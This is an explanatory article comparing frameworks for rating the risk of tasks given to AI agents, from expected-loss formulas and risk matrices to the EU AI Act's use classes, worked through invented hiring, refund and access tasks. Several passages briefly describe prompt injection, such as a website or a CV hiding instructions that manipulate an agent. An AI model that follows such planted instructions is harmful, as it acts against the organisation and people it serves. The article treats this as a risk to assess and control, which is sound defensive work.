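# Frameworks for Rating the Risk of Tasks Given to AI Agents

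## What it means to rate the risk of an agent's task

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. Organisations now give agents work that employees used to do, from answering IT tickets to paying refunds, and someone has to decide which work is safe to hand over and with what safeguards. Regulators, standards bodies, researchers and AI developers have published frameworks to help with that decision. Many of them share a definition of risk but sort tasks by quite different criteria.

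### Agents, tool calls and task types

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its guidance for organisations that deploy agents. That guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), instead lists features that agents usually share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system by its parts, which are at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools.

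A tool call is one action an agent takes through a tool, such as a database lookup, an email or a payment. Researchers can count and compare tool calls even when they know little about the agent behind them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a sample of 998,481 tool calls.

An agent's permissions are what it may read, change, execute or delegate. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. IMDA distinguishes the two using the example of a software engineering agent. One version may browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, so it has wide permissions and little autonomy. Another may search and read any files it chooses but cannot modify them. Anthropic adds that autonomy depends on the deployment and is not a fixed property of the model,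 so the same model can deserve different ratings in different jobs.

A task type is a kind of work that an organisation gives to an agent, such as issuing refunds. A run is a single instance of that work, and may take many tool calls. To issue one refund, an agent might look up the order, read the returns policy, send the payment and write to the customer.

### Three example tasks

Three invented tasks will serve to compare the frameworks.

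In the hiring task, an agent reads job applications and ranks 200 applicants a month for a recruiter, who decides. A wrong ranking mainly harms an applicant, who may never find out.

In the refund task, an agent issues 2,000 refunds a month, each up to $500, without anyone's approval. If every refund reached the limit, the company would pay out $1 million a month. Most errors would be small, and the company could measure them in dollars.

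In the access task, an agent makes 20 changes a month to the rules on who can enter the live systems that a company's customers and staff depend on. That is far fewer actions than in the refund task, but a single bad change could let an intruder in or lock out the people who would have to repair the damage.

### Why organisations rate tasks before delegating them

A risk rating should help decide whether an agent does a task at all, which permissions it gets and who must approve its actions. IMDA describes a case in which one exercise settled most of these decisions. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, put an agent in charge of its own IT tickets. Before the launch, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

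Each ticket type's score determined its tier. About 60% of tickets, including password resets, went into Tier 1, where the agent works without an engineer and a reviewer audits a selection afterwards. Another 30% went into Tier 2, where the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, and an engineer approves it before anything runs. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

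A ticket's risk rating depends heavily on how the company draws up its list of ticket types, so writing the list is part of the rating. Dayos puts "access requests" in Tier 1 and "permission modifications" in Tier 3, but a ticket could fit both descriptions.

Dayos's questions concern the task, while *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, also covers the AI system's record. An assessor rates how well defined the work is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the system has performed on that type of task. If the work is well defined and easy to verify, and the system has a "mature" record, the task gets Tier 4, the most autonomous level in the decision matrix, when errors would be minor, and Tier 2 when they would be serious. A system that has never done the task starts as "unproven" whatever its general abilities, and it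 can advance only on evidence from lower tiers, so the same type of task can be rated differently as the system's record changes.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar split for permissions. Agents can hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work with easily reversible actions, while in fields such as healthcare their permissions have to adapt to the risk.

All this work comes before the agent starts. The assessment template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires a register of task classes with an approved level of autonomy for each, and the organisation must complete the template before deployment and again whenever the agent's authority changes. US agencies have taken a similar line on timing. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for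 handling incidents with agents. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports, these include a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment. (The agencies write "SI agents", for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order that tells executive branch agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".)

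The volume of actions makes it hard for an organisation to have a person approve each one instead of rating task types. In the refund task, someone would have to check about 2,000 payments a month that they did not initiate, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that reviewers in this position tire and begin to approve actions without properly checking them. Having a second agent do the review does not fully solve the problem because, according to the same source, two agents give a weaker guarantee than two people would.

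*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points to what institutions already do, which is to approve rules and let people act within them. The paper gives this idea a formal shape, the "delegation envelope": the set of actions that an agent may take on its own. At the edge of the envelope the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must escalate or abstain. Often nobody can be certain whether an action satisfies the rules, so a second version of the envelope works with probabilities. Let R(a) be a score for the severity of action a. The agent may take the action if

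Pr(a satisfies the rules, given what the agent knows) ≥ α(R(a)),

where α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. With invented numbers, an agent might pay a $20 refund when it is 90% sure that the policy covers the case, and a $500 refund only at 99%. The severity rating thus sets how sure the agent has to be.

A task can be rated in advance only if someone can describe beforehand what it involves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that conventional risk management expects a full list of what an activity involves, which is not possible for an agent with a broad remit. Many such agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe. The usual remedy is to narrow what the agent may do until it fits the assessment, but this also rules out more ambitious uses. The paper raises two alternatives, without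 settling the question: agents could submit their plans for approval, or organisations could treat an agent like an apprentice and gather evidence of its fitness over time. The three example tasks are all narrow enough for the conventional method, but a general-purpose "digital worker" would be harder to assess.

### Two official definitions of risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the US AI Risk Management Framework that covers basic concepts, defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. For bad consequences, risk is a function of how large the harm would be and how likely the event is. NIST is revising the framework, and the web page for *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) mentions a White House instruction to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity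 and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those changes concerns the definition of risk.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems, excludes good consequences from its definition of risk. Point 2 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". For a harmful event, the two definitions mean the same thing. In the refund task, risk under either definition depends on how often the agent pays money it should not and how much that costs.

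Neither definition requires multiplication or any other calculation. "Composite", "function" and "combination" could describe a product of two numbers, a grid of verbal ratings, or a rule that puts a task in the top tier if the harm is severe enough, however unlikely it is. A framework can therefore adopt either definition without ever estimating a probability.

IMDA comes close to doing this. It calls risk a function of likelihood and impact, and lists five factors that affect impact and five that affect likelihood, but gives no weights or formula for combining them. An agent's access to external systems appears in both lists. Dayos departed further from the definition. It used three questions. The first was how bad things would be if the agent got a ticket wrong, and none was about how often that would happen.

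There are good reasons to rate risk without calculating it. NIST warns that poorly understood risks are hard to measure, whether in numbers or in words, and that failing to measure a risk does not show that it is high or low. It also notes that a system that replaces human work needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to construct. For example, a company may be unable to judge whether its refund agent makes too many mistakes because it never counted its clerks' mistakes.

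Some harms also cannot be measured in numbers. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project on the AI Act, starts from the problem that the word "risk" implies quantification, but the Act applies it to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgment as well. In the hiring task, an auditor could estimate how often the agent ranks a good applicant too low, but there is no agreed unit for the severity of losing a fair chance at a job.

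### The use, the system and the single action

Frameworks also differ in what they rate. Some rate the use, meaning the AI system's purpose and setting. The AI Act's related term, "intended purpose", covers the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. Other frameworks rate the system, based on the data it can reach, the changes it can make and its autonomy. Still others rate each action. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of agents' autonomy, treats the action as the "atomic unit" and scores each action together with its context.

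The refund task looks different under each of these. As a use, it is customer service with money involved. As a system, it is an agent that can make payments without approval. As a single action, it is one payment of at most $500, which a company could afford to lose if it went to the wrong person. An assessor who looked only at single payments could miss an agent that sends a hundred small refunds to the same fraudster. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in its own study. The researchers analysed tool calls in isolation, so they could not reconstruct how those calls added up to longer sequences of behaviour.

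A task type's risk can be rated by its purpose, the permissions a system needs to do it, or the actions it consists of. IMDA uses all three, with factors that include the domain of use, the agent's access to sensitive data and how reversible its actions are.

### Before and after safeguards, scores and tiers

Inherent risk is the risk of a task before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once the safeguards are in place. NIST takes its definition of residual risk, the risk left "after risk treatment", from an international standard. In the hiring task, the recruiter is a safeguard, so the inherent risk is that of a ranking nobody checks. In the refund task, the $500 limit could be a safeguard or part of the job description. Two assessors who agree on every fact may still rate the inherent risk differently because one treats the limit as a safeguard and the other treats it as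 part of the task.

Most ratings use an ordinal scale, such as "low, medium, high", which gives an order but no distances or ratios. Ordinal scales can also use numbers, which are easier to misread. Anthropic had its model Claude score the risk of tool calls from 1, for actions with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for actions that could cause substantial harm. Anthropic describes the scores as "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements". An action with a score of 6 is riskier than one with a score of 3, but not necessarily twice as risky. However, Anthropic averages the scores within groups of similar actions, which treats the distances between scores as equal.

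A risk tier is a level, such as low, medium or high, that determines which safeguards apply. Dayos's tiers work this way, and so do the AI Act's. According to *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the Act's requirements for an AI system depend on its level of risk. A score only describes a task's risk, so someone has to choose the cut-offs between tiers. That choice depends on risk tolerance, which is the organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST declines to prescribe a tolerance. Two companies could therefore agree on how risky the access task is, and one might delegate it while the other refused.

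### Four approaches

Organisations rate the risk of an agent's task in four ways. The first is to estimate how likely and how bad each possible harm is, either in numbers that add up to an expected loss or in ratings that a risk matrix (a grid of likelihood against consequence) converts into a level. The second is to classify the task by what the agent is being used for, as the EU AI Act does with its risk classes. The third is to score what the system can do, based on the agent's permissions, its autonomy and how many people, systems or records one failure could affect. The fourth, which AI developers use, is to rate the kind of task or the single tool call, and the rating helps determine whether the agent goes ahead, asks a person or stops.

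## Estimating probability and magnitude

An expected loss is a sum of money, such as $3,000 a month, so a company can use it to compare a payment task with a security task, check whether an agent saves more than it is likely to lose, and work out how much a safeguard is worth. A rating of "medium risk" doesn't allow these calculations. Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that a quantitative analysis can describe risk by a probability distribution of outcomes, while a qualitative one generally yields adjectives.

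### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

Engineers often define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, in units such as euros per year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page, gives that formula and then a more general definition by two American risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst writes one row for each scenario i, with a description sᵢ, a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ. The risk is the whole list:

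R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

For the access task, three rows might describe a change that lets an intruder in, one that locks out the repair staff, and one that blocks a few employees for an afternoon. Without the probabilities, the list describes what Kaplan and Garrick call a hazard. By that definition, Dayos rated something closer to hazard than to risk, because its ticket ratings left out how often errors would happen. Risk differs from hazard in that it takes safeguards into account. An ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. More safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero.

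Kaplan and Garrick call the formula "probability times consequence" misleading. For a single scenario, it can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. For a list of scenarios, it gives the expected loss, the sum of pᵢ × xᵢ, which is an average and leaves out how the losses are spread. They prefer a curve that shows the chance of losing at least any given amount. The analyst draws it by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, Kaplan and Garrick would draw a family of curves.

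The list of scenarios may be incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an early analysis of nuclear accidents, worried about the scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this criticism of the method but reject the conclusion that reactors should not go ahead, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. Similarly, a company that has clerks handle refunds instead of an AI agent still faces losses nobody has listed. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a row for "other" scenarios and assigning it a probability based on the evidence, including the fact that nothing of that kind has happened yet. This has not settled the matter. Kaplan (1997) added a "c", for "complete", to the formula, and Garrick, in a later paper, called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

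Kaplan and Garrick would reject another objection, that nobody has enough data on AI agents to use probabilities at all. They use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which a person can hold about an event that has never happened. They give the scale a fixed meaning with a lottery basket. Someone who puts the chance of a disastrous access change at 0.0001 is as confident of it as of drawing the one marked coupon from a basket of 10,000. On this view, a lack of data is the reason to use probabilities, although this doesn't make the estimates accurate.

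### Delegation Risk

The Delegation Risk Framework, a website on managing the risks of handing work to AI systems, applies the expected-loss formula directly to delegation:

Delegation Risk = Σ P(harm mode) × Damage(harm mode).

A harm mode is one way in which the delegate could cause harm. The full set of harm modes is the "delegation exposure", which is close to what Kaplan and Garrick call a hazard. The formula applies to people as well as machines, and the Delegation Risk Framework's *Core Concepts* uses the example of an employee who can write cheques. The harm modes are a clerical error (probability 0.01, cost $1,000), an unauthorised payment (0.001, $50,000) and fraud (0.0001, $500,000). Multiplying each probability by its cost gives $10, $50 and $50, for a total expected cost of $110. The employer can then ask whether the arrangement is worth more than that.

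A longer example, about a research assistant built from three AI components, shows how the method can guide spending on safeguards. The summariser has an expected loss of $150, the coordinator $520 and the component that deploys code $1,100, for a total of $1,770 against a monthly budget of $2,000. The code deployer uses up more than half the budget, mostly because of a 5% chance of deploying buggy code at a cost of $20,000. The designers then add a verifier that stops 99% of malicious deployments, which cuts the expected loss from malicious code from $100 to $1.

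The website puts the new total at $671, but that omits the $1,000 for buggy code, which the verifier does not reduce. The correct total is $1,671. The verifier is therefore worth $99 a month, not the $1,099 that the website's figures suggest, and a company that paid $500 a month for it would be overpaying. Anyone can find this error with a calculator because the website states every assumption, which would not be possible if an assessor had only written "medium risk, reduced to low".

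The same website compares the assistant with a nuclear power plant. If the plant has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident costing $10 billion, its expected loss is $10,000 a year. The assistant's corrected figure is about $20,000 a year, so by expected loss it is about twice as risky as the plant. Few people would accept that ranking, and Kaplan and Garrick's objection explains why. The plant's losses come all at once or not at all, and an average does not show this.

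### The three tasks in dollars

Every figure in the table below is invented, apart from the monthly volumes, which belong to the definitions of the tasks.

| Task | Calculation | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 2,000 refunds × 0.01 chance of error × $150 | $3,000 |
| Access | 20 changes × 0.0001 chance of disaster × $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Hiring, losses to the company | 0.001 chance of a legal claim × $500,000 | $500 |
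| Hiring, losses to applicants | 200 applicants × 0.02 chance of a wrong ranking × $5,000 | $20,000 |

If only the company's losses count, refunds carry the most risk and hiring the least. The three figures add up to an expected loss of $5,500 a month for all the work the company has delegated. Unlike worst-case losses, expected losses can be added in this way even when the harms are linked, for instance because one faulty model runs all three agents.

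Expected losses are more useful when compared with the benefits of delegation. Suppose the refund agent saves $8,000 a month in clerks' time and the access agent saves $1,600 in engineers' time. The refund task is the better one to delegate despite its larger expected loss, because the savings far exceed that loss. The access agent saves less than its expected loss of $2,000, but engineers make mistakes too. If they made disastrous changes half as often as the agent, their expected loss would be $1,000, so delegation would add $1,000 of expected loss and save $1,600. The decision about the access task therefore depends on the human baseline, which, as NIST warned, is hard to construct.

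The ranking depends even more on the probability of a disastrous change. If the true probability is 0.001, ten times the estimate, the expected loss is $20,000 a month and the access task ranks well above refunds. If it is 0.00001, the expected loss is $200 and the access task falls below hiring. A much smaller error would be enough to change which task ranks first, because the access and refund tasks tie at a probability of 0.00015. Correcting the estimate from experience would take years. At 20 changes a month, a probability of 0.0001 means an average of one disaster in about 42 years, and a probability of 0.001 means one in about four. Even at the higher probability, nearly four years in five would pass without a disaster. The calculation doesn't settle how accurately anyone can know such probabilities, but it does show that investigating this one would be more useful than counting refund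 errors more precisely, which would change the ranking little.

Averages also don't show how much losses vary from month to month. If refund errors are independent of each other, the company loses between about $1,500 and $4,500 in most months. The access task costs nothing in 998 months out of 1,000 and $1 million in each of the other two. Kaplan and Garrick's curves show that the refund task is far more likely than the access task to cost at least $1,000 in a month, but far less likely to cost at least $10,000.

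Refund errors might not be independent, though. A single fault, or a trick that spreads among fraudsters, could affect every payment in a month and lose up to $1 million, the most the refund limit allows. If the chance of that loss is 0.001 a month, it adds $1,000 to the expected monthly loss, and the refund task too has a small chance of a very large loss. An assessor who listed only "wrong refund, $150" would miss this risk.

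The result for the hiring task depends most on whose losses are included. The company's own expected loss is $500 a month. Including the applicants' losses raises the total to $20,500 and makes hiring the riskiest of the three tasks. Better probability estimates would not settle which figure to use. The $5,000 assigned to each wrongly ranked applicant is also a weak input, since this harm has no agreed price. Kaplan and Garrick allow one analysis to include several types of damage, such as deaths and property losses, without converting one into the other. A company could likewise report a $500 loss and four wrongly ranked applicants a month. This would describe the task more accurately, but the company would have no single figure to rank it by.

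### Ranges in place of single figures

A single estimate such as 0.0001 looks more certain than it is, but the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Calculator* lets the assessor enter a range instead. It represents each probability with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and each damage amount with a lognormal distribution, in which most values are moderate and a few are very large. The program draws 10,000 sets of values. For each set, it multiplies the probability of each harm mode by its damage and adds up the results.

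The built-in example has three harm modes:

| Harm mode | Average monthly probability | Median damage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing error | 5% | $500 | $25 |
| Security vulnerability | 1% | $5,000 | $50 |
| Incorrect recommendation | 8% | $1,000 | $80 |

The products come to $155, but the average of the simulation is $222 because the average of a lognormal distribution is exp(σ²/2) times its median, where σ measures the spread. For the security vulnerability, σ is 1, so the average damage is about $8,200 and the expected loss is $82 instead of $50. An assessor who multiplies a probability by the "typical" cost of an incident will therefore tend to underestimate the expected loss, and the error is greatest for harms whose costs vary most.

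The calculator also gives a 95th percentile of $557, which it wrongly labels as the worst realistic outcome, in one month out of 20. The program multiplies the chance of each harm by its cost without simulating whether the harm happens in a given month, so the spread shows only how unsure the assessor is about the average loss. If the three harms occur independently, the example's inputs imply no loss in about 87% of months and a loss above the $500 budget in roughly one month in ten. The calculator reports a 93.4% chance of staying within the budget, which implies exceeding it in about one month in 15. The gap would be far wider for the access task, because its small expected monthly loss represents a very rare loss of $1 million.

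Assessors without data can start from recommended values. For an "RL/Agentic" component (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards), these are a 20% monthly chance of harm and a median damage of $2,000. For ordinary deterministic code, they are about 1% and $100. After correcting for the lognormal average, the expected damage from each harm mode is about $730 a month for the agentic component and about $1 for the code. The recommended values depend on the type of component, not the task, so the refund agent and the access agent would start with the same risk, and an assessor would have to supply any difference between them.

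### Failure, harm and oversight

An agent can fail without harming anyone if a person or a program catches the error in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* (2026) gives this possibility its own term in the formula:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. The middle term is the probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of any harm that occurs. Tests of a model's accuracy mainly concern P(F), while approval steps, payment limits and monitoring affect the middle term. Because the terms are multiplied, halving either P(F) or the middle term halves the expected loss, so it makes sense to reduce whichever costs less to reduce.

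In the refund task, the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong. With no one checking, every error becomes a loss, so the middle term is 1. If a reviewer caught four out of five errors, the middle term would fall to 0.2 and the expected loss would fall from $3,000 to $600 a month. Review would therefore save $2,400 a month, or $1.20 for each of the 2,000 refunds. If a check costs more than $1.20 in staff time, the company loses money by checking every refund, but it could still check a selection. If the largest quarter of refunds accounted for half the losses, checking only those 500 would save $1,200 a month, or $2.40 per refund checked.

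The paper also looks for the effect in 203 finance-related incidents from between 1998 and 2025. It takes them from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and classifies them by keywords. The conditional probability of harm was 5.76 times as high for highly automated systems as for systems under human supervision. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.015) and held under other definitions of automation. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.53 to 8.37, so the true ratio could be modest or very large.

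The figure of 5.76 may also not measure what a reviewer would achieve, because highly automated systems differ from supervised ones in other ways, including speed and the kind of work they do. People are less likely to report a failure that did no damage, so the database may misstate the share of failures that led to harm in either group. The paper calls its analysis exploratory. Its case study of Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose automated trading went wrong in 2012, gives a return on oversight spending of 0.8 to 11.7 times, depending on the assumptions. If that is the benefit divided by the cost, oversight cost more than it saved at the low end of the range.

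Another limitation is that automation appears only in the middle term. An agent that chooses its own steps may also fail more often than one that follows a script, and a faster agent may do more damage before anyone intervenes. An assessor comparing two levels of autonomy may therefore have to change all three numbers.

### Australia's risk matrix

An organisation with no numbers to put into such formulas can use a risk matrix instead. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, guidance for Australian government bodies, has a grid with five levels of consequence and five of likelihood, which run from "rare" through "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" to "almost certain". For each consequence, the likelihood decides the risk level as follows:

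| Consequence | Low risk if the harm is | Medium risk if the harm is | High risk if the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | possible or less likely | likely or almost certain | (never high) |
| Minor | unlikely or rare | possible or more likely | (never high) |
| Moderate | rare | anything from unlikely to likely | almost certain |
| Major | (never low) | unlikely or rare | possible or more likely |
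| Severe | (never low) | rare | unlikely or more likely |

The assessor separately rates each kind of harm, including unfair discrimination, privacy breaches, security weaknesses, harm to individuals or the environment, and damage to public confidence in government.

The Australian method has changed since its first version. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI impact assessment tool*, 21 agencies tried out a draft, the "Pilot AI assurance framework", between September and November 2024. The pilot's *3. Threshold assessment* instructed assessors to take planned and existing safeguards into account, so a single rating covered the risk after mitigation. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool*, published in December 2025, keeps the ratings of likelihood and consequence but separates inherent from residual risk.

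The new edition of the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment* unusually defines inherent risk as the risk with existing baseline controls in place but before any new ones are added. This would settle the argument over the $500 limit in the refund task, because a limit that is already standard practice is included when rating inherent risk. An agency with strong existing controls could therefore record a lower inherent risk than an agency with weak ones for the same work.

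The three tasks fit into the grid as follows, if the labels have their everyday meaning and the likelihood covers a month of work.

| Task and harm | Likelihood | Consequence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund: wrong payments | Almost certain | Minor | Medium |
| Access: a change that costs $1 million | Rare | Severe | Medium |
| Hiring: a legal claim against the company | Rare | Major | Medium |
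| Hiring: applicants ranked too low | Almost certain | Moderate | High |

Harm to applicants ranks highest in both the grid and the dollar figures. The grid rates the other three items as medium, although their expected losses range from $500 to $3,000, so an agency that could afford only one safeguard could not use the grid to choose among them. Risk matrices also have mathematical faults beyond this loss of detail. The Australian questions, however, include applicants from the start, because they cover harm to individuals and decisions that affect them. A company that calculates only its own losses can overlook applicants.

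Ratings in words depend on the same assumptions as the numbers, but less visibly. If disastrous access changes are ten times as likely as the company thinks, the chance of one within a year is about 21%. An assessor might then move the task from "rare" to "unlikely", which would raise the level to high. The level also depends on the period assessed. A single refund has a 1% chance of an error costing $150, which an assessor could fairly call "rare" and "insignificant", and the level would be low. Over a month, errors are almost certain and the level is medium. Two assessors who agreed on every fact could therefore give the refund task different levels. Descriptions of each level can narrow such differences. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* gives examples for each consequence level, from insignificant to severe, such as "brief inconvenience" for an insignificant problem with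 access to a public service.

### The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

The Australian matrix applies to any kind of AI. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduces a rating method specifically for agents, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. Two of the three authors work at GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency.

ARC begins with Kaplan and Garrick's first question, what can go wrong, and uses the agent's capabilities to answer it. The refund agent can carry out business transactions and write to customers, while the access agent can manage systems. Each capability is linked to entries in a register of known risks, and each entry combines a source, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The source can be a capability, a component of the agent such as its memory, or the design of the whole system. The assessor then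 rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5. The impact rating takes into account the field of work, the use, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. Likelihood depends on factors such as how easily an attacker could repeat an attack and how much access they would need.

Under ARC, the organisation sets a minimum rating for impact and another for likelihood, instead of multiplying the two ratings, and risks that meet both minimums require safeguards. Khoo and colleagues give the example of an invented agent that researches topics on the web, for a company with minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection, in which a malicious website contains text that manipulates the agent, is rated 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so it requires safeguards. Of the 38 risks that apply to this agent, 10 meet both minimums, with 17 safeguards attached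 to them. A second invented agent writes and deploys simple web apps for people who cannot program. Of its 48 risks, 25 meet both minimums, partly because its company has a lower minimum for likelihood.

The separate minimums are simple to use and give developers a short list of things to fix, but they can remove risks that an expected-loss calculation would keep. In the access task, a change that costs $1 million might score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, while a wrong refund might score 1 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The research company's test would remove both, although their expected losses are $2,000 and $3,000 a month respectively. An organisation could keep catastrophic risks by setting their likelihood minimum at 1, but that would need an extra rule.

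ARC's likelihood scores also differ from probabilities. For the app-building agent, Khoo and colleagues rate the deletion of database tables or files at 4 out of 5 because a similar tool had already failed this way, though they note that such failures are "relatively rare". They rate prompt injection at 5 because attackers have succeeded in real cases and need no access to the system. Both ratings reflect evidence that a failure is possible, but neither gives the share of runs in which it would happen, which is needed to calculate an expected loss.

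### Singapore's factors

IMDA's framework for agents lists features of the agent and its work that should raise or lower an estimate of likelihood or impact. Singapore's digital minister launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026 (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

IMDA's original version lists five factors that affect impact:

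- how much error the field of work and the use can tolerate
- whether the agent has access to sensitive data
- whether it has access to external systems
- whether it can change data and systems or only read them, and how wide its range of actions is
- how easily someone can reverse its actions

Three more factors affect likelihood: the agent's autonomy, the task's complexity, and the agent's exposure to external systems that might contain malicious content. External access counts toward both impact and likelihood. An agent that sends data to outsiders can leak it, which raises the impact, while an agent that reads outsiders' text can follow instructions hidden in it, which makes a failure more likely.

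The current version, 1.5, is dated 20 May 2026 and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA added two likelihood factors. One is whether an outside party provides or operates the agent, since the organisation may then have little insight into how it works. The other is how complex the system is, for example whether several agents make decisions together. The five impact factors are the same, but their descriptions cover more. Sensitive data poses a greater risk if the agent can remember it between sessions, and an action is harder to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract. Assessors should also consider how many business processes depend on the agent and how critical those processes are.

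In the new version, IMDA also tells organisations to weigh the risk of a use against its benefits, which the January text did not mention at that point. An expected loss makes this comparison possible, but IMDA does not give organisations a common unit for it. IMDA adds that some work is better suited to a fixed, deterministic workflow than to an agent.

The factors show features of the three tasks that the dollar figures left implicit. The hiring agent can only produce a ranking, but its exposure to outside content is high because it reads documents written by strangers, and an applicant could hide instructions in a CV. The refund agent makes financial transactions, which IMDA gives as an example of work with little tolerance for error, and no one approves its payments. The access agent may never read anything from outside the company, but it changes systems that many others depend on, and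 a bad change could lock out the people who would reverse it.

In the list from Singapore's IMDA, autonomy makes the agent less predictable and errors more likely, which would raise P(F). In the financial formula, automation instead makes an error more likely to cause harm. Both effects could occur in the refund task, and they call for different safeguards. Giving the agent a fixed procedure would make it more predictable, while a reviewer would catch errors after the agent had made them.

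The factors show whether an estimate should go up or down, but not by how much. Exposure to outside content makes failure more likely, but an assessor still has to decide whether it raises a probability of 0.0001 to 0.00012 or to 0.001. If the probability for the access task is 0.00012, the company's expected loss from refunds is still larger than from access, but at 0.001 the expected loss from access is much larger.

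## Classifying by the purpose of the use

An assessor who classifies the access task by its purpose only checks whether it falls within a list of sensitive uses. The list already reflects a judgment about which uses are serious, so the assessor doesn't need to know whether the chance of a disaster is 0.0001 or 0.001. The main example is the list in the EU AI Act, and the fullest guide to reading it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

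### The case for a list

A company can learn a task's class before the agent does any work. Under the Act, a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must determine the class before selling the system or putting it into service. An estimate of the error rate, however, improves only with experience, and gathering enough could take decades for the access task.

A regulator can also check a purpose more easily than a probability. The European Commission explains that the provider sets out a system's intended purpose in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If a company claims that its agent ranks only 2% of applicants wrongly, an inspector would need data to challenge that figure, and the company may never have collected it. If the company instead denies that its product is for recruitment, the inspector can point to an advertisement with the words "rank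 your candidates". Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. A system also has the same class in every EU country.

A list can also protect people whose losses don't appear in a company's accounts. In the hiring task, most of the expected loss falls on the applicants. The European Commission justifies listing recruitment on the grounds that it is the main way into the labour market, so decisions there can affect a person's career and livelihood, and that employers have more power and information than applicants do. Once lawmakers list recruitment, an employer no longer decides whether applicants' losses count. The same concern for people is why the list includes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness but not AI that assesses only companies, even if far more money is at stake.

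The drawback is that the class doesn't depend on how often a system makes mistakes or how many people it affects. A system that ranks applicants has the same class whether it ranks them well or badly, and whether there are 20 of them or 20,000. The class can therefore determine which safeguards are compulsory, but not how much a company should spend on them.

### From banned to unregulated

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four tiers. The top tier, in Article 5, covers practices the Act bans, including social scoring, manipulative techniques, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Adding safeguards does not make these practices lawful. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, added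 bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery. These bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Article 6 of the Act defines the high-risk tier. It covers AI in certain products that need an outside safety check under EU law, such as some medical devices and lifts. It also covers the uses listed in Annex III, which matter more for office work. These fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

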